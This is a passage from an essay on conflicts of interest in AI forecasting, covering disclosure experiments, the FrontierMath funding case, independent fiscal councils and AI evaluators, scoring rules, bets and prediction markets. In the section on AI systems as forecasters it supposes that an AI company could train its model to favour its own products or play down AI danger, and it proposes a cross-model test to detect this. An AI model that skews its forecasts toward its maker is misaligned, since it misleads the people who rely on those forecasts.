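Disclosure made the advice $4 higher and the listeners' errors about 30% larger. The differences in earnings narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the rise in listeners' estimates is well short of it.

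The game was also flawed because most people underestimated the jars' contents, so inflated advice sometimes moved listeners closer to the truth. When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, listeners' average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further off than without disclosure.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes a second experiment that avoids this problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for $175,000 to about $200,000. Disclosure raised the average suggestion from $236,138 to $255,394. Listeners discounted the suggestions more, but not enough, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

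In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study, which also appears in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure, but she found little or no effect on listeners' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. When she combined her results with the original ones, listeners were still financially worse off with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes listeners' estimates worse.

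### Why advisers exaggerate more and listeners discount too little

An adviser who expects listeners to discount a forecast may exaggerate it to compensate. In the cheap-talk example, the company exaggerated more when fewer listeners took it literally. If disclosure cuts the share of literal listeners from a half to a quarter, the exaggeration grows from three years to six, and the remaining literal listeners are misled by the full six.

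Disclosure may also ease an adviser's conscience about giving biased advice, because the listener has been warned. Cain and his colleagues call this moral licensing. It should matter most for advisers who would otherwise hold back out of concern for the listener.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer in that direction, and others that it was random. The suggestions pulled their answers up or down, and neither warning made a significant difference to this effect.

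Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust her expertise more, though the effect was weaker if they stopped to think about it. Readers might similarly take a forecaster's disclosure that she owns AI shares as a sign that she knows the industry.

### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

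Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people trust advice less but follow it more. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain let people choose which of two dice to roll, each with its own list of prizes. Nearly everyone in a pilot test preferred die A, but some advisers got to roll too only if the person they advised chose die B. Without disclosure, 42% of the people they advised chose B. When the adviser had to state this interest in writing, 76% did, although they trusted the advice less. With larger prizes, 30% chose B without disclosure and 75% chose it with disclosure.

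The choosers said they felt uncomfortable turning the adviser down. A disclosure can sound like a request for a favour. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) found in *Insinuation Anxiety* that people also worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation.

The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. In one experiment, 77% of choosers picked the worse die after the adviser disclosed it. This fell to 60% when the experimenters' instructions disclosed it and the adviser knew, and to 43% when the adviser didn't know the chooser had been told.

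Fewer people also chose the worse option when they could decide in private. In another experiment, 71% chose the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 41% stuck with it once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Among people who decided in private from the start, 42% chose it with disclosure and 12% without.

Most readers of an AI forecast never meet the forecaster, so they feel little of this pressure. It is more likely to affect an investor meeting a founder in person, or an official who depends on a company for briefings. Both would do better to learn about the forecaster's stake from a third party and decide after the meeting.

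### When a hidden motive allows better advice

Disclosure can hurt even listeners who make no mistakes. Madarasz and Li (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, showed that an expert's advice can be more precise if she doesn't have to reveal her bias.

Suppose the company in the cheap-talk example wants to shift the investor's estimate by nine years. It may want his estimate to be too early, to attract investment, or too late, to avoid inspection, and the investor considers these equally likely. If the company must reveal which it wants, the investor can learn nothing from its forecast, because any conflict of seven and a half years or more leads to babbling, so his typical error stays at 8.7 years.

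If the company can keep its motive hidden, "soon" and "later" can both be informative. A company that wants an early date says "soon" if the milestone is less than 24 years away, while one that wants a late date says it only if the milestone is less than six years away. The investor plans for about 10 years after hearing "soon" and 20 after "later", and his typical error falls to 7.2 years. "Later" remains believable because even a company that wants an early date will say it if the milestone is far enough away. If the milestone is 28 years away, for example, that company would like him to plan for 19 years, so it prefers 20 to 10.

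A known bias can also make silence misleading. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may have no information. If listeners know she wants them to think highly of a product, they take her silence as a sign of bad news and undervalue the product when she has nothing to report. In that model, mandatory disclosure hurts listeners when the expert's bias is small.

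These results are a weak argument for keeping conflicts of interest secret in AI forecasting, because people can usually guess the motive without being told. They know, for example, that a founder raising money wants investors to expect rapid progress.

### Conflicts that advisers can refuse

In all these experiments, advisers couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein tested what happens when they can in *Nothing to Declare* (2014). Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, and listeners saw only a small corner of it. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired again, raising the average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

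When advisers could avoid a conflict of interest by choosing to be paid for accuracy, 63% accepted the conflict if it would stay secret, but only 33% did if they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of listeners who got within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked about as well as forcing them to, and every adviser who refused the conflict chose to say so. Disclosure helped here mainly by leading more advisers to refuse the conflict, so listeners didn't have to correct for biased advice themselves.

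Other studies found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when listeners could punish them, or when professional norms told them to put clients first. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In some, the adviser knew the narrow range in which the answer lay, so advice outside it had to be a lie. Cain was defending his own earlier results, but the objection applies well to AI. A forecaster who says AGI will arrive in 2029 can't be shown to be lying in that way, and may sincerely believe the forecast.

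Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, conclude that mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest can make the problem worse even when advisers have reputations to protect. They also suggest that the mandate may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### FrontierMath

One well-documented disclosure failure in AI measurement concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the test, but under their contract Epoch AI could not disclose this without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, against a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

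| Date | What the public learned | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Nothing about OpenAI's role | Nothing |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI had supported the benchmark | Suspect a conflict, but not judge how serious it was |
| January 2025 | OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 | Give o3's score less weight until someone tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have |

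The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper didn't mention OpenAI, as the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. One critic's phrase, "manipulative and disgraceful", became the headline of a Fortune article by Meyer (2025). In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open and promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access from the outset.

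The December acknowledgement was of limited use because it named OpenAI as a funder but didn't say what OpenAI had received. A company can fund a fair test, but if it also has the answers, it could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. This doesn't show that OpenAI did so. But anyone forecasting FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025 would have started from o3's result, so they needed to know how far to trust it.

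### Fund managers, shareholders and grant recipients

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read series of essays in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. At about the same time, he announced that he was starting an investment firm focused on AGI. Readers therefore knew that he could profit if others adopted his view, but not what he would buy. US rules require large fund managers to report many of their American shareholdings every quarter, but the reports can come as late as 45 days after the quarter ends. They also leave out private companies and short sales (sales of borrowed shares, which pay off if the price falls), so they can mislead readers about what a manager gains from a forecast.

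Staff at AI companies often hold shares, and readers can usually see where a forecaster works. When Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%, readers could guess that he had a financial interest in Anthropic, but not how large it was. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose how many its directors and top executives hold, but not how many an ordinary researcher holds. Even an exact figure would be hard to use, because the same shares give their owner reasons both to predict rapid progress and to play down its dangers.

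A stake can also belong to someone else in the household. Holden Karnofsky wrote about when transformative AI might arrive while helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and he told readers of his blog that his wife was Anthropic's president. Readers could infer that the stake was probably large, but not how much it was worth.

Grants are even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy was Epoch AI's main funder, according to *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, a news report reposted by Feedbagel. A reader who knows this still can't tell whether a forecast of slow progress would put the next grant at risk.

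### Disclosures that a reader can use

A forecaster who says only "I have investments in AI" tells readers very little. One who says "About half my savings are in shares of AI companies, and I would lose most of it if progress stalled" gives the direction and rough size of the stake. To estimate how much a stake that size has changed the forecast, readers still need track records like those of stock analysts. Disclosure can also make people too suspicious. *'You feel like you've been duped'*, a study of British health professionals, cites research in which disclosure reduced trust even when the adviser's and client's interests matched and the advice was good.

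Disclosing a conflict to an expert may help, because the expert can discount the forecast for everyone else. Investors seem to have applied such a discount themselves when they treated a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst as a "sell". Expertise alone isn't enough, though. In a study reported by Carnegie Mellon University, most scientific peer reviewers were confident that they could correct for a disclosed conflict. But Michael Callaham, a journal editor and one of the researchers, said that most reviewers don't change their assessments and usually can't describe an effective way to do so. An editor who publishes AI forecasts would need a rule, such as printing each interested forecast beside one from someone without the same stake.

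If a conflict of interest is removed, no one has to correct for it. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for moving from revealing conflicts to resolving them, though there is less research on how well this works. Graham and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of conflicts of interest in biomedical research and called for more evaluation of policies other than disclosure.

Withholding 50 FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI partly removed the conflict of interest, because outsiders could then test OpenAI's models on problems whose answers the company didn't have. Refusing OpenAI's money would have gone further, but Epoch AI had approached several other funders first and might not have been able to build the benchmark without that funding. Individual forecasters can decline to forecast their employer's products or sell their shares, though selling won't undo beliefs they formed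 while holding them. A chief executive can't give up his interest in his own company so easily.

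## Independent forecasting bodies

Finance ministers can't give up their interest in the budget, and chief executives can't give up theirs in the company, but someone else can make their forecasts or at least check them. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) counts 39 public bodies doing this kind of work for government budgets at the end of 2016, two-thirds of which had started after 2007. No organisation in AI has quite the same role, but several do part of the job.

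### The British, American and Dutch models

Three of the best-known bodies are Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB).

| | OBR (2010) | CBO (1974) | CPB (1945) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Makes the government's official forecasts | Gives Congress its own forecasts and estimates what bills will cost | Makes the forecasts behind the Dutch budget |
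| Access to data | Legal right to government information | Legal power to request it from agencies | Works inside the government |
| Funding | The Treasury | Congress, year by year | Mainly the economics ministry |
| Appointment | The Chancellor nominates and MPs approve | Leaders of the House and Senate | Ministers |

The CBO is the most clearly separate from the government it checks, because it works for Congress and the president can't dismiss its director. But the president can ignore its forecasts. The CPB looks like the least independent of the three, since it is formally part of a ministry, yet Dutch governments have to base their budgets on its figures. Beetsma and colleagues think that old institutions like the CPB can rely on their reputation, while new ones need legal protection.

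The OBR depends on the government in several ways. The Treasury gives it about £6.4 million a year and runs the recruitment of its senior committee, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). The Treasury has fixed the budget for three years, which makes it harder for it to punish an unwelcome forecast by cutting funds. Government departments also draft the tax and spending forecasts. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) describes dozens of meetings at which its committee challenged officials about their drafts. The committee reported that it had received all the information it asked for and had faced no pressure to change its conclusions. Outsiders can't fully check this account, but the OBR publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers.

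### Whether independence reduces bias

Euro-area governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that before the financial crisis, only one forecast by a euro-area government showed a breach two years ahead. In practice, these governments breached the limit more often than European governments outside the euro.

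Governments already over the limit made the most optimistic forecasts. Among them, those with an independent body that published its own budget forecasts were less optimistic, by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU country was legally required to use the independent forecasts, so these governments chose to forecast less optimistically when another body was publishing its own figures.

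These results may exaggerate the effect, because governments that care about honest forecasts are more likely to create such bodies. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge this problem. The three most over-optimistic governments in their data, Greece, Ireland and Portugal, had no fiscal council until 2010 or later. Austria, Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands had had one for years. Comparing these two groups would show a large difference even if the councils did nothing. Frankel and Schreger controlled for the state of each country's economy and budget, but not for lasting differences between countries.

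Beetsma and colleagues dealt with those differences by comparing each of 27 EU countries with itself before and after it had a council. They found no clear effect on optimism about growth, and only weak evidence of less optimism about the budget. The evidence for better accuracy was somewhat stronger. With a council, the typical error in forecasts of the primary balance (the budget balance before interest payments) was smaller by about 1% of GDP, or two-thirds of the average error, though this result is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

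Councils may affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts because far fewer outsiders forecast the government's budget. Banks and research institutes publish many growth forecasts, so a government whose own growth forecast is far from theirs stands out.

Comparing a country before and after it creates a council doesn't fully answer the objection, because a government may create one just when it decides to be more careful. Councils that governments didn't choose to create would provide a better test. From 2011, EU law pushed member states to set up independent bodies, including some states that might not have done so otherwise. Beetsma and colleagues tried to compare these councils with ones that countries had created on their own initiative, but had too few cases to get a reliable answer.

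More recently, *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) examined 55 European and Latin American countries, using differences in when councils were introduced. Errors in growth forecasts shrank within two years of a council's introduction, and errors in revenue and spending forecasts shrank after four to five years. We would expect faster improvement if governments had already become more careful when they created the councils. The delay is consistent with governments changing their forecasts after years of public scrutiny, but new councils also need time to learn the job.

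Frankel and Schreger cite a study from 2000 which found that US presidents' budget officials forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Differences between countries can't explain the gap, because both were forecasting the same economy. But the forecasts aren't fully comparable, because a president's forecast normally assumes that Congress will pass his policies, while the CBO's assumes that current law will stay in place.

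Readers can make a similar check without a new institution. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) compared government forecasts with private ones in 31 countries. The government forecasts were generally more over-optimistic, and they were more likely to be too optimistic when they were well above the private ones. The same check would have worked badly for AI in the past two years, because company leaders forecast what models could do more accurately than most outsiders did.

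### Independent and still wrong

The OBR has overestimated annual growth five years ahead by an average of 0.7 percentage points, Reuters reported in 2025. That suited successive chancellors, whose borrowing targets usually applied several years ahead. But outside forecasters with no motive to help chancellors were also too optimistic. One year ahead, the OBR has underestimated growth by an average of 0.4 points, according to excerpts from its 2025 evaluation published by MNI, and an office trying to please ministers would have little reason to do that.

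Most of the errors came from forecasts of productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. Productivity grew by 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5% a year in the decade after. The OBR assumed that growth would return to roughly halfway between the two (Resolution Foundation, *Trend setters*, 2025). *The Missing Link* (Chadha, 2023) attributes the long run of errors to this habit of expecting a return to the average, which most other forecasters shared.

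In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) cut its assumption for productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, still about twice the growth rate of the previous 15 years. If productivity kept growing at 0.5%, the £22 billion surplus the OBR forecast on the day-to-day budget for 2029–30 would become a £6 billion deficit.

The OBR still seems to have been an improvement. The government said, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's earlier ones. The evidence comes from *The OBR's forecast performance* (Atkins and Lanskey, 2023), which covers 27 forecasts. But the OBR was assessing its own forecasts, and the two institutions forecast in different decades with different shocks, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from independence.

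An independent forecaster can also go wrong because of the assumptions it has to make. The OBR must assume that the government will do what it says. In March 2024 it forecast borrowing of £87 billion for 2024–25, but the actual figure was £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Inflation and interest rates explain part of the gap. Another part came from the October 2024 budget, in which a new government raised departmental spending.

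The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, so a government can improve its forecast by promising savings it may never make. In November 2025 the British government said departments would absorb the full cost of support for children with special educational needs from 2028–29, but it hadn't identified savings to cover the extra £6 billion. The OBR could warn readers about this, but it couldn't replace the government's plan with a more believable one. An AI evaluator who assumed that a company would follow its published safety policy would have the same problem, since companies can rewrite those policies.

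### Who does this work for AI

Several organisations test AI models or forecast their progress, with very different degrees of access and independence.

| Body | What it does | What it can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models and reviews companies' risk reports | Some unreleased models and internal evidence | Mainly donors |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI trends and runs benchmarks | Mostly public information | Grants and commissioned work |
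| Forecasting Research Institute | Surveys experts and superforecasters | Mostly public information | Mainly grants |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, sometimes before release | Some unreleased models | British government |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and helps develop standards | Some unreleased models | US government |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research for governments | Mostly published research | Mainly governments |

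None of these bodies makes a forecast that a company has to use, and the ones that have the most access also depend most on the companies' cooperation. METR and the two government institutes got their access largely through agreements with the companies, whereas the OBR has a legal right to the data it needs. A company can also decide how much of the evidence METR may publish, as Anthropic's redactions showed.

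The two government institutes are independent of the companies but not of their own governments. Britain has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models its institute tests, in the hope of attracting investment. When the US Commerce Department renamed its centre in 2025, it also asked the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That job would be harder if the centre found that American models were dangerous.

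Private grants raise a different worry. Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute have both taken money from Open Philanthropy, which has long been worried about AI risk. Any resulting bias in their forecasts would probably be towards alarm. The LEAP panel's median date for AGI is 2050, which suggests that the funding hasn't had much effect on that forecast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract with OpenAI contained a secrecy clause that did more obvious damage.

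The International AI Safety Report has the broadest backing, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has strong public views on the dangers of AI, but many other experts contribute, and readers can look up most of the research it cites. The report can't cover much that AI companies haven't published.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

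The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it disliked what METR was hearing. To tell, outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy, and to know how the company had treated similar breaches.

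The case is bad for METR's access, whoever is right. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and may leave out the most useful part of the answer. British officials who brief the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) are safer because a law and a published agreement set out what the OBR may ask for. AI companies and evaluators could agree in advance what staff may share and who will settle disputes.

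### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might seem ideal as independent forecasters because they need no salary and have no career to protect. By the middle of 2026 they were about as good as skilled human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test comparing the two (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity here means that the institute found no statistically reliable difference, so a small gap might remain.

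AI systems have also done well in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. One built by the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, and on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a stake in these results, but he cautions that they are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters were still slightly ahead of AI systems in Metaculus's own spring tournament comparing the two. By November, Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on such questions.

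De Neufville says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A regulator could therefore use such systems to check hundreds of company forecasts without hiring a panel for each.

But regulators often need to know what will happen if they pass a particular rule. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. Both AI systems and human superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In the early summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

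A system built on an AI company's model may not be disinterested about AI. The company chooses the training data and which answers to reward, so it could make the model more hopeful about the company's products or less worried about catastrophe. It might do this unintentionally by training the model to reassure anxious users. Forecasting start-ups also have a stake, since they sell more if customers believe in AI. The 5% forecast was far too low, which is weak evidence against a bias towards hype.

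Researchers could look for favouritism by asking systems built on different companies' models the same questions. Suppose a system built on OpenAI's model gives OpenAI a 40% chance of having the best model next year, while systems built on Anthropic's and Google's models both give it 25%. If, across many such questions, each system gives the company behind its model better odds than the other systems do, the forecasts are probably biased.

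This wouldn't reveal a bias that all the companies share, such as a tendency to play down the danger of AI in general. Using a model whose weights anyone can download would at least stop its maker from quietly changing the answers later, but the maker would still have a stake in what people believe about AI.

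## Scores, bets and legal liability for forecasters

Independent forecasters can offer an alternative to a company's forecast, but they give the company no reason to report its own honestly. Scoring rules, bets and laws are meant to provide that reason by penalizing false forecasts. The penalty has to be large compared with what the forecaster gains from being believed, and in AI that gain can be enormous.

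### A penalty that makes honesty pay

The founder in the earlier example privately thinks her system has a 30% chance of passing a test. Suppose she has to pay a penalty equal to the gap between her forecast and the outcome. If she forecasts r, she pays 1 − r if the system passes and r if it fails. She expects to pay 0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r, or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is lowest when r is zero. She would therefore forecast 0%, although she believes the chance is 30%.

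Squaring the gap solves this problem. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let the penalty be (r − x)². A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to pay

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast the founder gives, and the first is zero only if she reports her belief. She expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 30% and 0.30 if she says 60%.

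A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they actually believe. There are many proper rules, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the logarithmic one the second best known. Forecasters usually call the average of the squared penalties the Brier score.

Even a proper rule can fail to produce honest forecasts if the forecaster dislikes risk. If she says 50%, her penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, while if she says 30%, it is either 0.09 or 0.49, so a cautious person may report a number closer to 50% than she believes. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes how to adjust the payments for this, but whoever sets them has to know how much the forecaster dislikes risk.

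Forecasts that affect the outcome cause a different problem. Suppose the founder can attract enough money to give her system a 60% chance by saying 60%, or a 90% chance by saying 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, but her expected penalty would be 0.24 for the first and only 0.09 for the second. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for changing the world in this way, and constructs a class of rules that doesn't.

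### When the forecaster has another stake

Now suppose the founder gains k dollars for each unit of probability she reports, so that moving from 0% to 100% would earn her k. Her penalty is λ(r − x)² dollars, where λ is the most she can lose. She expects to end up with

$$kr-\lambda\left[(r-p)^2+p(1-p)\right].$$

This is highest where k = 2λ(r − p), so her best report is

$$r=p+\frac{k}{2\lambda}.$$

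To keep the exaggeration under five percentage points, λ has to be more than 10k. If k is $1 billion and she believes 30%, she will say:

| Maximum penalty λ | What she reports |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% |
| $1 billion | 80% |
| $2.5 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 35% |

A good reputation on a forecasting website might be worth $100,000 to an interested forecaster, which is far too little to deter her from misreporting. A penalty of up to $10 billion would deter her, but nobody would agree to it. Even if she honestly forecast a 30% chance, she would expect to pay $2.1 billion because the outcome is uncertain, so someone would have to pay her a large fee to make a forecast.

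Scoring works much better for people with small stakes. A maximum penalty of only $10,000 is enough to keep an academic honest if sounding confident would gain them $1,000, and a professional forecaster may stand to lose that much if her record suffers.

Investors who knew k and λ could subtract the exaggeration, as in Kartik's model of lying costs, unless the penalty was so small that every founder said 100%.

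Investors could instead cancel the founder's stake by charging her k dollars for each unit of probability she reports. She would then gain nothing by exaggerating, and even a small penalty would keep her honest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) identifies all the payments that achieve this when the decision maker knows the expert's stake exactly, and gives limits on how far the expert will misreport when the decision maker doesn't. In the example, a 10% error in estimating a $1 billion stake would leave $100 million uncancelled, and keeping the exaggeration under five percentage points would still require a maximum penalty of $1 billion.

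### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A track record can look good even if the forecaster knows nothing. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run whatever happens, without knowing anything about the subject. She has to choose her forecasts partly at random, because otherwise an opponent could make it rain whenever she gave a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry whenever she gave a higher one.

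In one method, the forecaster uses only whole percentages and records how often events happened after each one. Suppose events she called 40% likely have happened more than 40% of the time, and events she called 41% likely less than 41% of the time. For the next event, she picks randomly between 40% and 41%, with odds that depend on the size of the past errors. If the event happens, the record for 40% gets worse and the record for 41% gets better. If it doesn't, the reverse is true. The two effects roughly cancel on average, so neither record can stay far off. She can always find such a pair, or a number with no error, because events she called 0% likely can't happen too rarely and events she called 100% likely can't happen too often.

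Many other tests have the same weakness. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) found that an ignorant forecaster can pass many of the tests that a well-informed one would probably pass. The tests she can't pass use what she would predict given data nobody has seen yet. For example, an AI forecaster could be asked today what she will say next year if a certain model passes an evaluation, and if it fails. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructed a test that strategic forecasters can't beat.

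Few AI forecasters have made enough predictions to use Foster and Vohra's method. A simpler trick is to hide one important lie among many honest forecasts. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance but reports 90%, she adds an expected 0.36 to her penalty for that question, but only 0.0036 to her average over 100 questions. A good average score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's honesty on the one question where she has a lot to gain.

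### What a public bet reveals

Someone who risks $20,000 to win $2,000 should think she has at least a 91% chance of winning. Miles Brundage accepted those odds in his bet with Gary Marcus on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, although the money will go to charity. A bet also forces both sides to agree on precise wording and a deadline, which most public claims about AI lack.

The result of one bet is weak evidence about who has better judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16% or more, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8% or less. AI won gold in 2025, so Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result favours a forecast of 16% over one of 8% by only two to one, and a gold medal was unlikely under both.

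People can disagree about who won even a specific bet. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years AI would be able to draw pictures that correctly combined several unusual details. He declared victory that September but withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures qualified. He won the bet in 2025.

Refusing a bet is weak evidence that a forecaster doubts his own forecast. In 2024 Marcus offered Musk a $1 million bet against his prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and Musk didn't take it up. He may have had doubts, but $1 million is also too little for him to bother with. Accepting such a bet would also be weak evidence of belief, because a wealthy chief executive might regard the loss as cheap advertising.

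### Traders who want to move the price

A prediction market lets people bet on whether an event will happen by trading contracts that pay $1 if it does. A price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. A company might buy contracts just to raise the price and impress investors, but this gives other traders a chance to profit by selling to it.

In a laboratory market run by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006), some traders had an incentive to manipulate the price, but they didn't make it less accurate because the other traders compensated by changing the prices at which they would trade. Yiling Chen, Xi Alice Gao, Rick Goldstein and Ian Kash concluded from theory that distrust can stop a market from combining what its traders know, but that the price can often still reflect all the information if everyone knows that a trader has an outside stake.

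Prediction markets about AI may be easier to manipulate because AI companies are rich. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a company spends $1 million on contracts that cost 60 cents each and pay $1 if it happens. The company can expect to lose about $500,000, which is trivial if a higher price helps it raise billions. Other traders can correct the price only if they have enough money and confidence to take the other side.

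Some traders can also change the outcome they are betting on. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, modelled two people who first trade in a market and then cast the votes that determine its payoff. Employees of AI companies can similarly influence outcomes, since an engineer who has bet that a model won't come out by June may be able to delay it.

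### Bets on distant dates and extinction

Markets are much less useful for the dates that matter most in AI debates. Suppose one contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2045 and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Together they cost $1, and the stakes earn no interest. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, $1 in 19 years is worth about 40 cents today. Even if one trader is certain that AGI will arrive by then and the other is certain it won't, each values their contract at only 40 cents, so together they would pay $1 for contracts they value at 80 cents.

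At that interest rate, nobody should trade on a question more than about 14 years away. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on the stakes, but traders still have to trust that the exchange will exist in 2045.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* offers another approach.

That 2023 paper studies markets that compare each trader's report with that of a later, better-informed trader, without waiting for the event. Such a market could settle a question about 2045 this year. But its accuracy depends on the traders having no other stake, and *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) notes that its authors knew of no scheme of this general kind that handles outside incentives.

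Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so in 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. In effect, Caplan lent him money at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who expects the world to end before a loan falls due has reason to take it, but would do better with a cheaper one from a bank. Someone who just needs cash might accept Caplan's terms while thinking the risk is zero. Accepting the terms is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the borrower thinks extinction is.

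### Trading on inside knowledge

The people who know most about an AI company's next model usually aren't allowed to bet on it. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* summarises an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. Unusual Whales relied on signs such as account age and bet size, so some of the trades may have been lucky guesses.

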